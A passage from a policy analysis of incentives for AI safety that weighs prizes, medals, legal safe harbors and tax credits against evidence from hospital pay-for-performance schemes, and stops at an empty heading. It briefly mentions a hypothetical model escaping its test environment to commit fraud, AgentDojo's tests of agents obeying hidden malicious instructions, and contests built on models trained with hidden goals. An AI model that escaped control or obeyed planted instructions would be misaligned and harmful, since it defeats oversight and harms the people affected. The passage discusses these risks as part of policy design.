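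Gai (2025), in *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures*, looked for an effect of the program as a whole by comparing infections after two operations it covers, hysterectomy and colon surgery, with infections after operations it doesn't cover. None of the eight main comparisons showed a clear change when penalties began. That isn't conclusive, because hospital bills identify infections poorly, and the same surgical teams might have improved care for both groups. Gai also cites a 2024 analysis of 2,896 hospitals by Wood, Beauvais and colleagues that did find fewer hospital-acquired conditions, though it had little data from before the program. The program probably had little effect, but the evidence is weaker for the threat of a penalty than for the penalty itself.

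The results may have been weak partly because the ranking was a poor guide to safety. In *Identifying Poor-Performing Hospitals in the Medicare Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*, Soltoff, Koenig and colleagues (2018) simulated measuring the same hospitals again with no change in their care. Only about 40 percent of the 768 penalized hospitals had scores statistically different from the cutoff, and 18 percent would have escaped the penalty on a second measurement by luck alone, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why chance alone may identify HAC program's low-performing hospitals*. The American Hospital Association, whose members pay the penalties, helped produce the study, according to its *HACcidental Penalties* (2018).

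The formula mattered even more than luck. *Measurement matters* (Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues, 2021) scored the same data from 1,704 hospitals with the formulas Medicare used in four successive years. Only 15 percent of penalized hospitals would have been penalized under all four. In the first two years, accidental punctures and cuts counted for between a third and a half of the program's composite safety measure because they are common. By the fourth year, after Medicare had taken into account the harm they cause, they counted for less than 1 percent. The study may overstate the problem for large hospitals, since most of the hospitals it counted as penalized had no infection data and were scored on the composite alone. Medicare also generally announced the changes after the scoring period had ended, too late for hospitals to respond.

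Some hospitals may also have ranked badly because they looked harder for problems. ECRI (2015), a patient safety organization, describes a study in which researchers gave hospitals a quality score from 0 to 8 based on features such as accreditation and advanced services. Medicare penalized 67.3 percent of hospitals with the highest score and 12.6 percent of those with the lowest, even though higher-scoring hospitals did better on nine of ten other published measures. High-scoring hospitals may also have had sicker patients. Ryan, Lawton and Sheetz (2020), in *Evaluating and Improving CMS’ Hospital Safety Program*, point out that hospitals vary widely in how they test for and report these problems.

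### How often the better model loses

AI testers control how many items they use, so they can calculate how often chance will produce the wrong winner. Suppose model A fails 1.0 percent of the time and model B fails 1.2 percent of the time. On a test of 1,000 items each, A should fail about 10 and B about 12. But the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

√(0.010 × 0.990 / 1,000 + 0.012 × 0.988 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0047,

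or 0.47 percentage points, which is more than twice the true difference of 0.2 points. B scores better about 30 percent of the time and ties about 8 percent of the time. If a coin toss settles ties, the worse model wins one time in three.

| Items per model | Chance that the worse model wins |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 15,000 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 1% |

Testing both models on the same items reduces the number of items needed to pick the better one, if the models tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose both fail on 0.8 percent of items, A alone fails on another 0.2 percent, and B alone fails on another 0.4 percent. The shared failures cancel out, so about 4,100 items are enough to reduce the chance of picking the wrong winner to 5 percent.

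More competitors make the problem worse. If one developer's model has a failure rate of 1.0 percent and four others have rates of 1.2 percent, the best model wins a test of 1,000 separate items only a little more than a third of the time. A funder could avoid false precision by splitting the prize among all the models whose scores are too close to distinguish, or by paying every developer whose failure rate is clearly below a fixed limit.

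Even a perfectly accurate ranking would motivate some developers much more than others. Suppose the prize is $10 million and a developer can spend $1 million on extra safety work. If the work raises a close contender's chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent, it is worth $2 million to that developer. If it raises a trailing developer's chance from 2 to 5 percent, it is worth only $300,000, so that developer won't do it. A developer far in the lead has little reason to do more either. Paying every developer that meets a fixed limit also does little to motivate those far from it, but one developer's success doesn't reduce another's chance of being paid.

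### Prizes for solving a problem

Prizes have also paid researchers outside the frontier developers, for whom $50,000 can be a large sum. In 2024 and 2025, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a competition that offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks. Three winners received $50,000 each, and five others received $20,000 each. One of the top winners, AgentDojo, tests whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email. Paying for new benchmarks is useful because models quickly outgrow old ones. But the judges had to choose winners before anyone could know whether better scores on the winning benchmarks would lead to less harm.

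The Inverse Scaling Prize shows how a sponsor can limit what it pays for disappointing entries. In 2022 its organizers offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. They decided that no entry deserved a first or second prize and awarded only 11 third prizes of $5,000 each. A grant program would have paid for the research regardless of the results.

The AI Cyber Challenge was much larger. DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The contest was about using AI for security, but its design could carry over to prizes for making AI models safe. The organizers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, so they knew what a successful system should find. In the final in August 2025, the seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired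 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, which is good evidence that they hadn't merely learned to pass the test.

DARPA used a ranking to divide the final prizes, paying $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three teams. But teams earned points by finding and fixing flaws that others could check. The finalists also released their systems for anyone to use, so the public benefited from the losing teams' work too. A mistake in the order of the top three would therefore have mattered much less than one in a safety ranking that customers rely on.

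An AI safety contest could also use planted flaws. Organizers could train a model to pursue a hidden goal, such as favoring one company's products, and pay teams whose methods reveal it. They would need several models with different hidden goals, and some with no hidden goal, so that teams couldn't win by guessing or by raising false alarms. But planted goals might be easier to find than goals that arise by accident.

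### Medals and public leaderboards

Arbel would add prestige to the money through a presidential medal modeled on the Baldrige award, a US government honor for well-run organizations that carries no cash. Arbel cites an estimate that Baldrige's benefits were about 820 times its costs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, commissioned that analysis. Arbel's other example is a workplace safety program that lets its members fly a special flag. Members' injury rates are about 50 percent below their industries' averages, but the program's top tier admits only worksites that already have below-average rates, so the gap doesn't show how much the flag improved safety.

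Arbel argues that "prestige cannot be reliably fabricated", because a developer can't consistently fake the technical achievement needed to top a leaderboard or win the respect of peers. But nursing homes improved their public star ratings by not reporting serious falls, and AI companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Ratings can also disagree without anyone cheating. Patient Safety Learning's *Little evidence that penalties are getting US hospitals to improve* describes hospitals that Medicare penalized for hospital-acquired conditions while giving them five stars, its highest overall rating.

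Arbel's claim is more convincing for the medal, particularly if winners have to publish a method that other researchers can try. A company would find it hard to fake a method that also works for its competitors. A leaderboard of problems solved is better than a ranking of models by average score, but it would need a strict definition of "solved", or developers would rush to announce weak solutions.

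The medal could become too common. If three are awarded each year and only five frontier developers are eligible, each developer would win three times in five years on average, and the medal would soon mean little. Opening it to universities, nonprofits and small companies would keep it scarce. Judges should also be free to give no medal in a bad year.

A $10 million prize is trivial to a company with billions of dollars in sales, but a respected medal might help it recruit researchers or strengthen its safety staff in arguments with managers. Surgeons' strong response to report cards suggests that professional pride can matter more than money, although a medal for a whole company may affect individuals less than a report card with their own name on it.

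### What a good prize would require

The strongest argument for prizes is that a government can pay only for success, accept entries from anyone, and have independent teams reproduce the result before it pays. The government doesn't have to guess in advance which researchers or methods will succeed.

Suppose a government offers $20 million for a defense that cuts successful jailbreaks by 90 percent. It could require that:

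- the defense works on three models that the entrant didn't build;
- it refuses no more than 1 percent of harmless requests that the models would otherwise answer;
- attackers write new jailbreaks after seeing how it works;
- two independent teams reproduce the result from the published method.

These rules guard against defenses that work only on familiar attacks or make the models useless. Anyone who meets them has produced something valuable, even if another entrant did slightly better.

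Entrants have to pay for their research long before they can win. A team with a one in ten chance at the $20 million can justify spending at most $2 million, and it needs to have that money up front. This favors rich entrants, much as Premier's bonuses seem to have worked best at hospitals with healthy finances. DARPA reduced the problem by paying each of its seven finalists $2 million after the semifinal, a year before the final. Staged payments give up part of the advantage of paying only for success, but they help small teams stay in the contest.

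A prize can also persuade a developer to publish a method that it would have kept secret. The developer would publish only if the prize exceeded the commercial value of secrecy, which for a frontier developer could easily be more than $20 million. The prize would probably attract more entries from universities and small companies, which have less to lose by publishing. However, they would need access to models powerful enough for the results to matter.

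Some important work doesn't suit a prize. Nobody can submit proof that a company will handle next year's incidents honestly, and a prize for "making AI safe" would leave judges to decide what that means. Even a clearly stated problem may not stay solved, because attackers adapt and developers build new kinds of models. The government could hold back half of the $20 million for a year and pay it only if the defense still works on the models and against the attacks in use by then.

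## Safe harbors for developers that pass

Unlike a prize, which goes to a few winners, a safe harbor can reward every developer that passes a check, and it requires no government spending. But people harmed by AI lose some of their power to sue. Several US states took up the idea in 2025 and 2026, though the laws passed so far give developers far less protection than the early proposals would have.

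### How legal protection works as a payment

A safe harbor is worth the damages and legal fees it saves the developer. If it halves a 5 percent chance of having to pay $4 billion, it is worth $100 million, as in the earlier example, but a safer competitor with a 1 percent chance would gain only $20 million. Among developers that pass, a safe harbor is therefore worth the most to those most likely to cause harm, whereas hospital bonuses are larger for better scores.

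The value of a safe harbor also depends on its legal form. Immunity is the strongest, because the claim fails even if the developer was careless. An affirmative defense can be nearly as strong, because it lets a developer escape liability by proving a stated fact, such as that it held a certificate. A rebuttable presumption that the developer was careful leaves the injured person to prove carelessness. Someone suing for negligence normally has to do that anyway, so the presumption may add little unless the law also demands stronger proof. The weakest form only lets the jury hear about the certificate and decide how much it matters.

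### The original bargain

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the strongest safe harbor. A government commission would license private verifiers, and developers could opt in. Each verifier would publish safety and security standards and audit its developers once a year. In exchange, certified developers would be immune from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when other people misuse their models.

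If a criminal used a certified model to defraud someone, the victim couldn't sue the developer. The victim could still sue if the model escaped from the developer's test environment and committed the fraud by itself. The immunity would cover ordinary negligence by the developer, but not recklessness, deceit or gross negligence.

Ball's main argument is about legal certainty. Without a new law, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, in whatever order lawsuits arrived. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few would set a precedent that other developers could follow. Private verifiers could update their standards faster than a legislature and compete on cost and methods.

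Ball also compares AI developers to phone companies, which don't have to compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone. The comparison is imperfect, because a phone company can't train its network to refuse a fraudulent call. Ball's own list of safeguards includes resistance to jailbreaks and monitoring for illicit requests, tasks for which Ball says only the developer can take primary responsibility. That seems a good reason to hold developers liable when they do these tasks badly.

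A government could offer less than full immunity. Ball suggests limiting immunity to incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, developers would get only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection. A government could also replace immunity with that presumption for all claims, but Ball expects that some developers would then decline to join.

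### What the states have done

| Measure | What passing brings in a lawsuit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio H.B. 628 | A presumption against liability that is hard to rebut | Introduced in the 2025–26 session; expires at the end of December unless passed |
| Connecticut pilot | Evidence that a developer can use in some private lawsuits | Law; runs from October 2027 to March 2031 |
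| California SB 813 | Evidence, which doesn't settle the case | Law; the state must set criteria for verifiers by January 2028 |
| Virginia study | Nothing | Law; report due November 1, 2026 |
| Illinois audit law | Nothing; audits are compulsory | Signed in July 2026 |

California started with something close to Ball's bargain. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that certification was at first an affirmative defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators weakened this to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care and later removed that too. The governor signed the final version on September 9, 2026. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit (GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), and no developer has to hire a verifier. California is therefore setting up verifiers but giving developers hardly any legal protection for using them, so developers may join mainly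 to impress customers.

Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) allows up to five verifiers. A developer can use a verifier's certificate as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, not in actions brought by the state. The certificate counts only for risks that the state approved the verifier to check. A developer can't rely on it after acting recklessly, misleading the verifier or failing to make a required correction.

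This law replaced the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which was similar but required each verifier to sign an agreement with the state that set the verifier's minimum standards. The new law lets verifiers set those standards themselves, though they must still submit their metrics and targets when they apply.

Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* comes closest to rewarding results. It would require a verifier to name measurable outcomes for each risk it covers, with baselines, targets and data sources, and the attorney general would decide whether the verifier's plan was adequate. This is more demanding than certifying that a company has a safety policy, but it would share the hospital schemes' problems. A verifier that took its baseline from an unusually bad year could expect improvement by chance alone, and some of the worst risks have no outcomes to count.

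Ohio's reward would be large. An injured person could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". The evidence would have to show that the developer committed a listed form of misconduct and that this caused the injury. The list includes acting recklessly and hiding a newly found risk, but not ordinary carelessness. The presumption would therefore work much like immunity for a developer that was honest with its verifier and did what the verifier required.

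The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* only orders a study of whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, what other states do and what a system of verifiers would cost.

Some bills would protect developers just for disclosing information. The federal RISE Act would shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish certain documents about the model. Illinois SB 3444 would limit frontier developers' liability for some catastrophic harms if they publish safety reports and don't cause the harm recklessly or intentionally. Neither appears to have become law. Like Medicare's pay-for-reporting, these bills would reward a company for publishing information, whether or not the information was reassuring.

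Illinois also has a new law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The federal FRONTIER Act bill would make outside assessment compulsory too. A government that can require audits doesn't need to offer legal protection to get developers to participate, and it avoids the problem that safer developers are more likely to volunteer.

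### The cheapest way to pass

A developer can get a certificate by making its model safer or by preparing for the test, for example by training on questions like the verifier's. Which it chooses depends on the scheme. In an invented example, a developer starts with a 5 percent chance of having to pay $4 billion in damages, and either option is enough to pass. Real safety work costs $60 million and cuts the chance to 3 percent, while test preparation costs $15 million and leaves it at 5 percent.

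The table adds each option's cost to the damages the developer would expect to pay, in millions of dollars.

| Scheme | Do nothing | Prepare for the test | Do the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbor | 200 | 215 | 180 |
| Certificate halves liability | 200 | 115 | 120 |
| Certificate removes all liability | 200 | 15 | 60 |
| Certificate halves liability; 20 percent chance that an audit exposes test preparation and cancels it | 200 | 135 | 120 |
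| Certificate halves liability; damages would be only $400 million | 20 | 25 | 66 |

Without a safe harbor, the developer does the safety work because spending $60 million on it saves $80 million in expected damages. If a certificate halves liability, preparing only for the test costs $5 million less overall than doing the work. The developer then skips the work, and the public faces a 5 percent chance of harm instead of 3 percent. Full immunity widens the gap to $45 million. A modest chance of being caught gaming the test makes the safety work the cheapest option again. A company with little to fear from lawsuits doesn't apply for the certificate.

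Developers have more reason to do safety work, rather than just prepare for the test, when the safe harbor protects them less. In this example, safety work costs $45 million more than test preparation and reduces damages by $80 million, so it is the cheaper way to pass only if the developer stays liable for more than 45/80, or 56 percent, of the damages. A safe harbor that removes a third of the liability would meet this condition, but one that removes half would not.

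A safe harbor can also lead developers to do safety work that the threat of lawsuits alone would not. If the work cost $100 million, a developer without a safe harbor would not do it, because it would raise the developer's total cost from $200 million to $220 million. If a certificate halved the developer's liability, and preparing for the test were not enough to pass it without doing the safety work, the work would lower the total to $160 million. Supporters' claim that legal protection improves safety depends on having a test of that kind.

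The case for safe harbors is stronger for disasters so large that the company couldn't pay the damages. A company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that in court, even if it causes $1 trillion of harm, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. Reducing its liability in exchange for required precautions could then be worthwhile. But these rare disasters are the ones that tests are least able to rule out, so a verifier would have to inspect precautions such as security and emergency plans.

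### No reward for going further

A pass mark gives developers no reason to do better than the mark. The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework likewise paid nothing extra above a maximum score on each indicator. In 2006, officials raised the maximum for some indicators. In a 2015 study, Yan Feng, Ada Ma and other economists compared these indicators with unchanged ones at Scottish practices. Raising the maximum improved performance by about 1.8 percent on average, with a gain of 13 percent at low-performing practices and only 0.2 percent at high-performing ones.

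A safe harbor could have a worse effect above the mark than the UK payments did. A doctor who reached the maximum gained nothing by going further but still had all the earlier reasons to treat patients well, whereas a certified developer loses one of its reasons to prevent harm. Suppose the developer in the example has done the safety work, and spending another $30 million would cut its chance of paying damages from 3 to 2 percent. Without a safe harbor, this would reduce its expected damages by $40 million, more than the work costs. With half the liability gone, the reduction would be only $20 million, less than the work costs.

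A government could reduce this problem by offering protection in steps. A developer whose model passes 90 percent of a test might get a 10 percent reduction in damages, and one whose model passes 98 percent might get a 30 percent reduction. The test would need to be precise enough to tell these levels apart. The government could also raise the required scores on a published schedule, so that developers have time to improve their models before they lose protection.

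### When doctors follow guidelines

In medicine, a safe harbor rule protects doctors from malpractice claims if they follow accepted clinical guidelines. In 2014, Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 malpractice claims from Oregon to see what difference such a rule would have made. It would have changed the result in the doctor's favor in only about 1 percent of the claims. The researchers suggested that the rule might do more to improve patients' safety, by encouraging doctors to follow guidelines, than to reduce doctors' legal costs.

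A likely reason is that doctors who follow an accepted guideline seldom lose in court anyway. If the same were true of AI, a safe harbor would give careful developers little extra reward. It would mainly help developers that could pass the test and still lose a negligence lawsuit, whom governments have the least reason to protect.

The comparison has limits. Malpractice law has a long record of verdicts, so doctors and their insurers can estimate their risk. AI developers have few precedents and no settled standard of care, so they might pay more for certainty. The Oregon study applied the rule to old claims, so it couldn't show how doctors would have behaved if they had known about the protection. Clinical guidelines also often rest on trials that measured patient outcomes, while an AI verifier would usually have much weaker evidence that its standards prevent harm.

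### Private inspectors in hospitals

Hospital accreditation is the closest healthcare parallel to private AI verifiers. A US hospital has to meet federal safety conditions before Medicare will pay it. To show that it meets them, it can undergo a state inspection or hire a private accreditor that Medicare has approved. Accreditation gives a hospital access to Medicare's money, while a safe harbor would give an AI developer protection from lawsuits, but both make a public benefit available on the basis of a private body's approval.

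In 2018, Lam, Jha and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states had inspected, using records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-inspected ones, according to Healthcare Dive. After common operations, the rate was 2.4 percent in both groups. The journalist Carolyn Crist reports that readmissions for medical conditions were also slightly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4 percent compared with 23.2 percent), but patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-inspected ones.

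Hospitals that choose accreditation may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, so even the small gaps may not be due to accreditation. The study also compares two kinds of inspection, so it doesn't show whether inspection is better than none. For AI, the result is mildly reassuring because private inspectors did not do noticeably worse than public ones, but it gives little reason to hope that they will do much better.

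Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. He cites a count of 170 studies, of which 135 favored accreditation or certification, 22 were neutral, nine had mixed results and four were negative. But such a count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, and researchers may be less likely to publish findings of no effect. Pellegrini's point about outcomes is fair, but if accreditation makes hospitals much safer, it is reasonable to expect fewer deaths.

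Barnett and colleagues found better results during accreditation visits. AI developers may likewise perform better during annual audits, so verifiers would need access to records from the rest of the year.

### What keeps a verifier strict

When developers choose and pay their verifiers, a verifier can win business by being lenient. California's law allows developers to pay verifiers at market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result, such as a bonus for a pass. A verifier that fails a client may still lose next year's fee, which could be a fifth of its income because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

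Esther Duflo and other economists studied this problem in an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, so rechecks might catch fewer false reports. But the experiment is strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor.

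Ball relies on a different safeguard. If the government finds that a verifier was negligent, it can revoke the verifier's license, and every developer the verifier certified then loses its protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier known to be lax.

In the earlier example, suppose a lenient verifier accepts test preparation and a strict one requires the safety work. If a certificate halves liability, a 5 percent chance that the lenient verifier will lose its license before any harm occurs is enough to cancel its $5 million advantage. If a certificate removes all liability, the chance would have to be 22.5 percent. Strong protection weakens the threat of lawsuits and also makes leniency more tempting.

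The government may also hesitate to punish a verifier that many companies depend on. One accreditor, the Joint Commission, had approved about 85 percent of the accredited hospitals in Lam's study. If one verifier certified four of the five frontier developers, revoking its license would leave all four without protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. A narrower penalty, such as a fine or losing the right to issue one kind of certificate, might be easier to impose.

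Ohio's attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's license if a model it certified caused a material harm of the type the verifier was supposed to prevent, although the attorney general could first give the verifier a chance to fix the problem. Even a careful verifier could lose its license under this rule. If it certifies ten models, each with a 1 percent chance of such a harm every year, the chance of at least one harm within five years is about 40 percent. Connecticut can act only if the harm reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods, which is fairer but requires officials to prove what went wrong.

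Ohio's rule also has a gap, because the presumption against liability depends on whether the model was certified at the time of the injury. A developer could therefore keep its protection for the accident that caused its verifier to lose its license, and lose that protection only for later accidents.

Paolo Bova and co-authors used a mathematical model to study how governments should pay verifiers. In the model, developers choose whether to act safely, verifiers choose how much effort to put into checking, and both tend to copy the most successful strategies. Paying verifiers only when they catch unsafe developers works badly, because once checking has made developers act safely, verifiers find nothing, earn nothing and stop checking. Developers can then become careless again. The researchers recommend paying verifiers routinely and withholding the money when the government finds that they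 missed unsafe behavior they should have caught.

This result is about simplified companies and isn't evidence from a real market. It also assumes that the government can discover what a verifier missed. Serious AI harms may be too rare to reveal this, so the government would have to recheck a random sample of certified models itself. Suppose checking a model thoroughly costs a verifier $1 million more than checking it carelessly, and the government pays $4 million per model but withholds the payment if it finds careless work. If the government rechecks one model in five and always detects careless work, a careless verifier saves $1 million per model and loses $800,000 on average. Rechecking one in three raises the average loss to about $1.3 million, which is more than the verifier saves.

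A state could combine these safeguards by collecting fees from developers, assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund. This would reduce the competition that supporters of private verification want, since developers could no longer choose a verifier with cheaper or better methods. Random assignment could also give a developer of medical tools a verifier that knows little about medicine, so the state might have to pick at random from a short list of verifiers qualified for each kind of product.

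## Tax incentives for safety spending

A tax credit for safety research pays developers based on what they spend, so nobody has to score or certify a model. The government instead has to decide which spending counts as safety research and estimate how much of it would have happened without the credit.

### The proposals

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25 percent tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Under its *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer could claim the credit only if it spent more on this research than in the previous year. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions for security, and keep a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would expire after ten years. Some of the eight qualifying research areas are clearly about safety, such as protection against attacks, but others,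 such as data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", include work that product teams do anyway.

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a wider plan that combines a tax credit for safety research, a credit for buyers of secure AI products, and recapture, which means taking back tax benefits from developers that prove unsafe. The recaptured money would pay for public safety work. According to the tax scholar Doron Narotzki's review of a 2025 draft, the research credit would cover staff training, tests against attacks, and research on how models reach their decisions. The draft also included extra taxes on developers that create preventable risks.

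Neither plan appears to have entered a bill. The advocacy group hoped to get its credit into the 2025 budget package, Axios reported. The law Congress passed that July lets companies deduct all domestic research costs immediately, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. This deduction helps capabilities research as much as safety research. Two bills from 2026 contain related credits, but for training workers. The *AI Workforce Training Act* (BillTrack50, 2026) would cover 30 percent of the cost of teaching employees about AI, up to $2,500 each. A broad AI bill by Representative Ted Lieu (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a tax credit section on cybersecurity education.

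### What an extra dollar earns

Suppose a developer raises its safety spending from $100 million to $120 million. The developer receives $5 million if the 25 percent credit covers only the increase, or $30 million if it covers all safety spending once spending has risen. The group's memo could be read either way.

Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's own explanation, points to the larger figure, because it applies the rate to all $40 million that a hypothetical developer spends. But it then describes the resulting $10 million as tax-exempt income, which is worth much less than a credit. A $10 million credit cuts a company's tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income from the 21 percent federal corporate tax cuts it by only $2.1 million.

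| Rule | Value to the developer this year | What one more dollar of spending earns |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the increase over last year | $5 million | 2.3 cents, after next year's loss |
| 25% of all spending, if it exceeds last year's | $30 million | 25 cents, but next year's target rises by $1 |
| Tax exemption for income equal to 25% of all spending | $6.3 million | 5.25 cents, and next year's target rises by $1 |
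| 25% of spending above a fixed $100 million | $5 million | 25 cents |

The first rule is much weaker than it looks because the baseline moves. An extra dollar of safety spending this year earns 25 cents, but it also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the dollar is worth

0.25 − 0.25/1.10 ≈ 0.023,

or about 2 cents. This assumes that the developer qualifies in both years. In the credit's final year, an extra dollar would earn the full 25 cents, so a developer would do best to put off new spending until then.

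Congress made a similar mistake in 1981. The original US research tax credit paid 25 percent of research spending above a company's average for the previous three years. An extra dollar of research spending raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years, so the credit on that dollar was worth only about 4 cents at the same discount rate. In 1989 Congress replaced the moving average with a baseline tied to a company's past ratio of research to sales.

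Even so, the economist Bronwyn Hall estimated in 1993 that the original credit produced about $2 billion of extra research a year and cost about $1 billion in lost tax. A credit that covers only increases in spending costs the government little, so it can be good value even if its effect is small. This partly justifies the first rule, though the incentive is weaker than the 25 percent a government might expect.

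A moving baseline also rewards uneven spending. A developer that spends $100 million every year earns no credit, while one that alternates between $80 million and $120 million spends the same on average but earns $10 million every second year, or $30 million if the credit covers all of that year's spending rather than only the increase. It could alternate by changing when it pays its bills, or by hiring and firing safety researchers.

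Covering all spending gives developers a stronger incentive but pays for a lot of work they would have done anyway. If a developer's safety spending was going to grow by 20 percent a year from $100 million, it would collect about $109 million over three years without changing its plans.

A fixed baseline avoids both problems at first but would soon be out of date in an industry growing this fast. A government could instead set the baseline at a share of each developer's total research spending. With a 5 percent share, a developer that spends $2 billion on research would earn the credit on safety spending above $100 million. If its research budget doubled, so would the baseline. An extra dollar of safety research would still earn about 24 cents, and a developer would earn nothing unless it devoted more than 5 percent of its research spending to safety, at least on paper.

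### Paying hospitals to buy record systems

The US has also paid healthcare providers for inputs. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals and doctors money to adopt electronic health records, up to $44,000 per doctor through Medicare. Providers had to use a certified system for specified tasks, but the payments did not depend on whether patients' health improved.

Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha found in 2017 that the share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments and 14.2 points a year afterward. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The payments therefore seem to have added about 8 points a year, a far larger effect than most quality bonuses have had.

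Much of the money still went to hospitals that would have bought a system anyway. In 2015 David Dranove, Craig Garthwaite and co-authors studied independent hospitals, where adoption rose from 48 percent in 2008 to 77 percent in 2011. They estimated that without the payments, adoption would have reached 67 percent in 2011 and 77 percent by 2013. Only about one in eight of the hospitals with a system in 2011 had therefore adopted it because of the money. Because the government paid the others too, each additional adoption cost about $48 million.

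The benefits to patients took longer to appear. A 2018 study by Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein found slightly higher death rates at hospitals whose systems had more functions at the start, but the rates improved as the systems matured. An evaluator who looked only at the first year might have concluded that the systems were harmful, and counting purchases would not have shown whether patients benefited.

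One software company also allegedly gamed the certification. In 2017 eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle US government claims, without admitting fault. The government alleged that the certification test used 16 drug codes, and that the company had typed those 16 into its software instead of making it handle the full list.

It is harder for an inspector to verify that an AI engineer spent last week on safety research than that a hospital has a record system, because whether work counts as safety research depends much more on how the company describes it.

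### The orphan drug credit

Arbel and Eyal model their proposal mainly on the tax credit for rare-disease drugs, which the Orphan Drug Act created in 1983. The credit covered 50 percent of the cost of clinical trials until Congress cut it to 25 percent in 2017. Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed how they used it. A credit for AI developers could likewise influence which project a research director gives the next team of engineers. Arbel cites OpenAI, which promised 20 percent of its computing power to a safety team and, by Arbel's account, gave it 1 or 2 percent.

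Companies have since developed hundreds of drugs for rare diseases, but the credit isn't solely responsible. The same law gave each successful drug seven years of protection from competitors, which can be worth far more than the credit. In 2008 the economist Wesley Yin found that the law led to a lasting increase in new trials for the more common rare diseases, but a more limited response for the rarest. The incentives seem to have worked best where companies could expect substantial sales. A safety credit may similarly do most for research that nearly pays for itself, such as making models more reliable for business customers, and least for preventing rare disasters that mostly harm people outside the company.

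The orphan drug credit also has a clearer boundary than a safety credit would. A disease generally qualifies if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans, and the Food and Drug Administration has to approve a drug's orphan status. Even so, Yin reported in 2009 that companies had also responded to the credit by developing drugs for narrow subgroups of patients with common diseases. Some of those drugs were presumably useful, but Congress had intended the credit for rare diseases.

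Eyal and Arbel accept that AI safety has no equally clear test. According to Narotzki, they would start with broad, auditable categories of spending and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favor capabilities research. This approach is reasonable for a small credit, but broad categories are the easiest to abuse.

### How much research Chinese companies relabeled

The best evidence on this kind of abuse comes from China, where companies that spent enough on research paid 15 percent tax on their profits instead of 25 percent. To qualify, a medium-sized company had to spend at least 4 percent of its sales on research. Suppose such a company had sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3.5 million. By describing 500,000 yuan of office costs as research, it could cut its tax bill from 2.5 million to 1.5 million yuan.

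Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu used tax records to study the policy in 2021. Many companies reported just enough research to qualify, and these companies had unusually low other administrative costs, which suggests they had relabeled some of those costs as research. The economists estimated that companies had relabeled 24.2 percent of the research they reported. The policy also produced real research, and the economists concluded it could still be worthwhile if other companies benefited even modestly from that research.

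AI developers may not relabel as much, since the tax authorities and the companies are very different. But relabeling at a rate of 24 percent could more than cancel out a reported increase in safety spending. If a developer reports that its safety spending rose from $100 million to $120 million, and 24 percent of the new total is relabeled, its real safety spending is about $91 million. If the original $100 million was all genuine, the developer receives a credit for increasing safety spending even though it cut that spending by about $9 million.

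In the Chinese study's simulations, a tax cut with a spending threshold did better than an ordinary tax credit when relabeling was common. One likely reason is that an ordinary credit pays for every relabeled yuan, while the tax cut pays nothing extra for spending beyond the threshold. But a company just below the threshold has a lot to gain from relabeling a small cost. If the American credit covered all spending, a developer that spent $100 million last year could earn about $25 million by relabeling one dollar.

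### Would rich companies bother?

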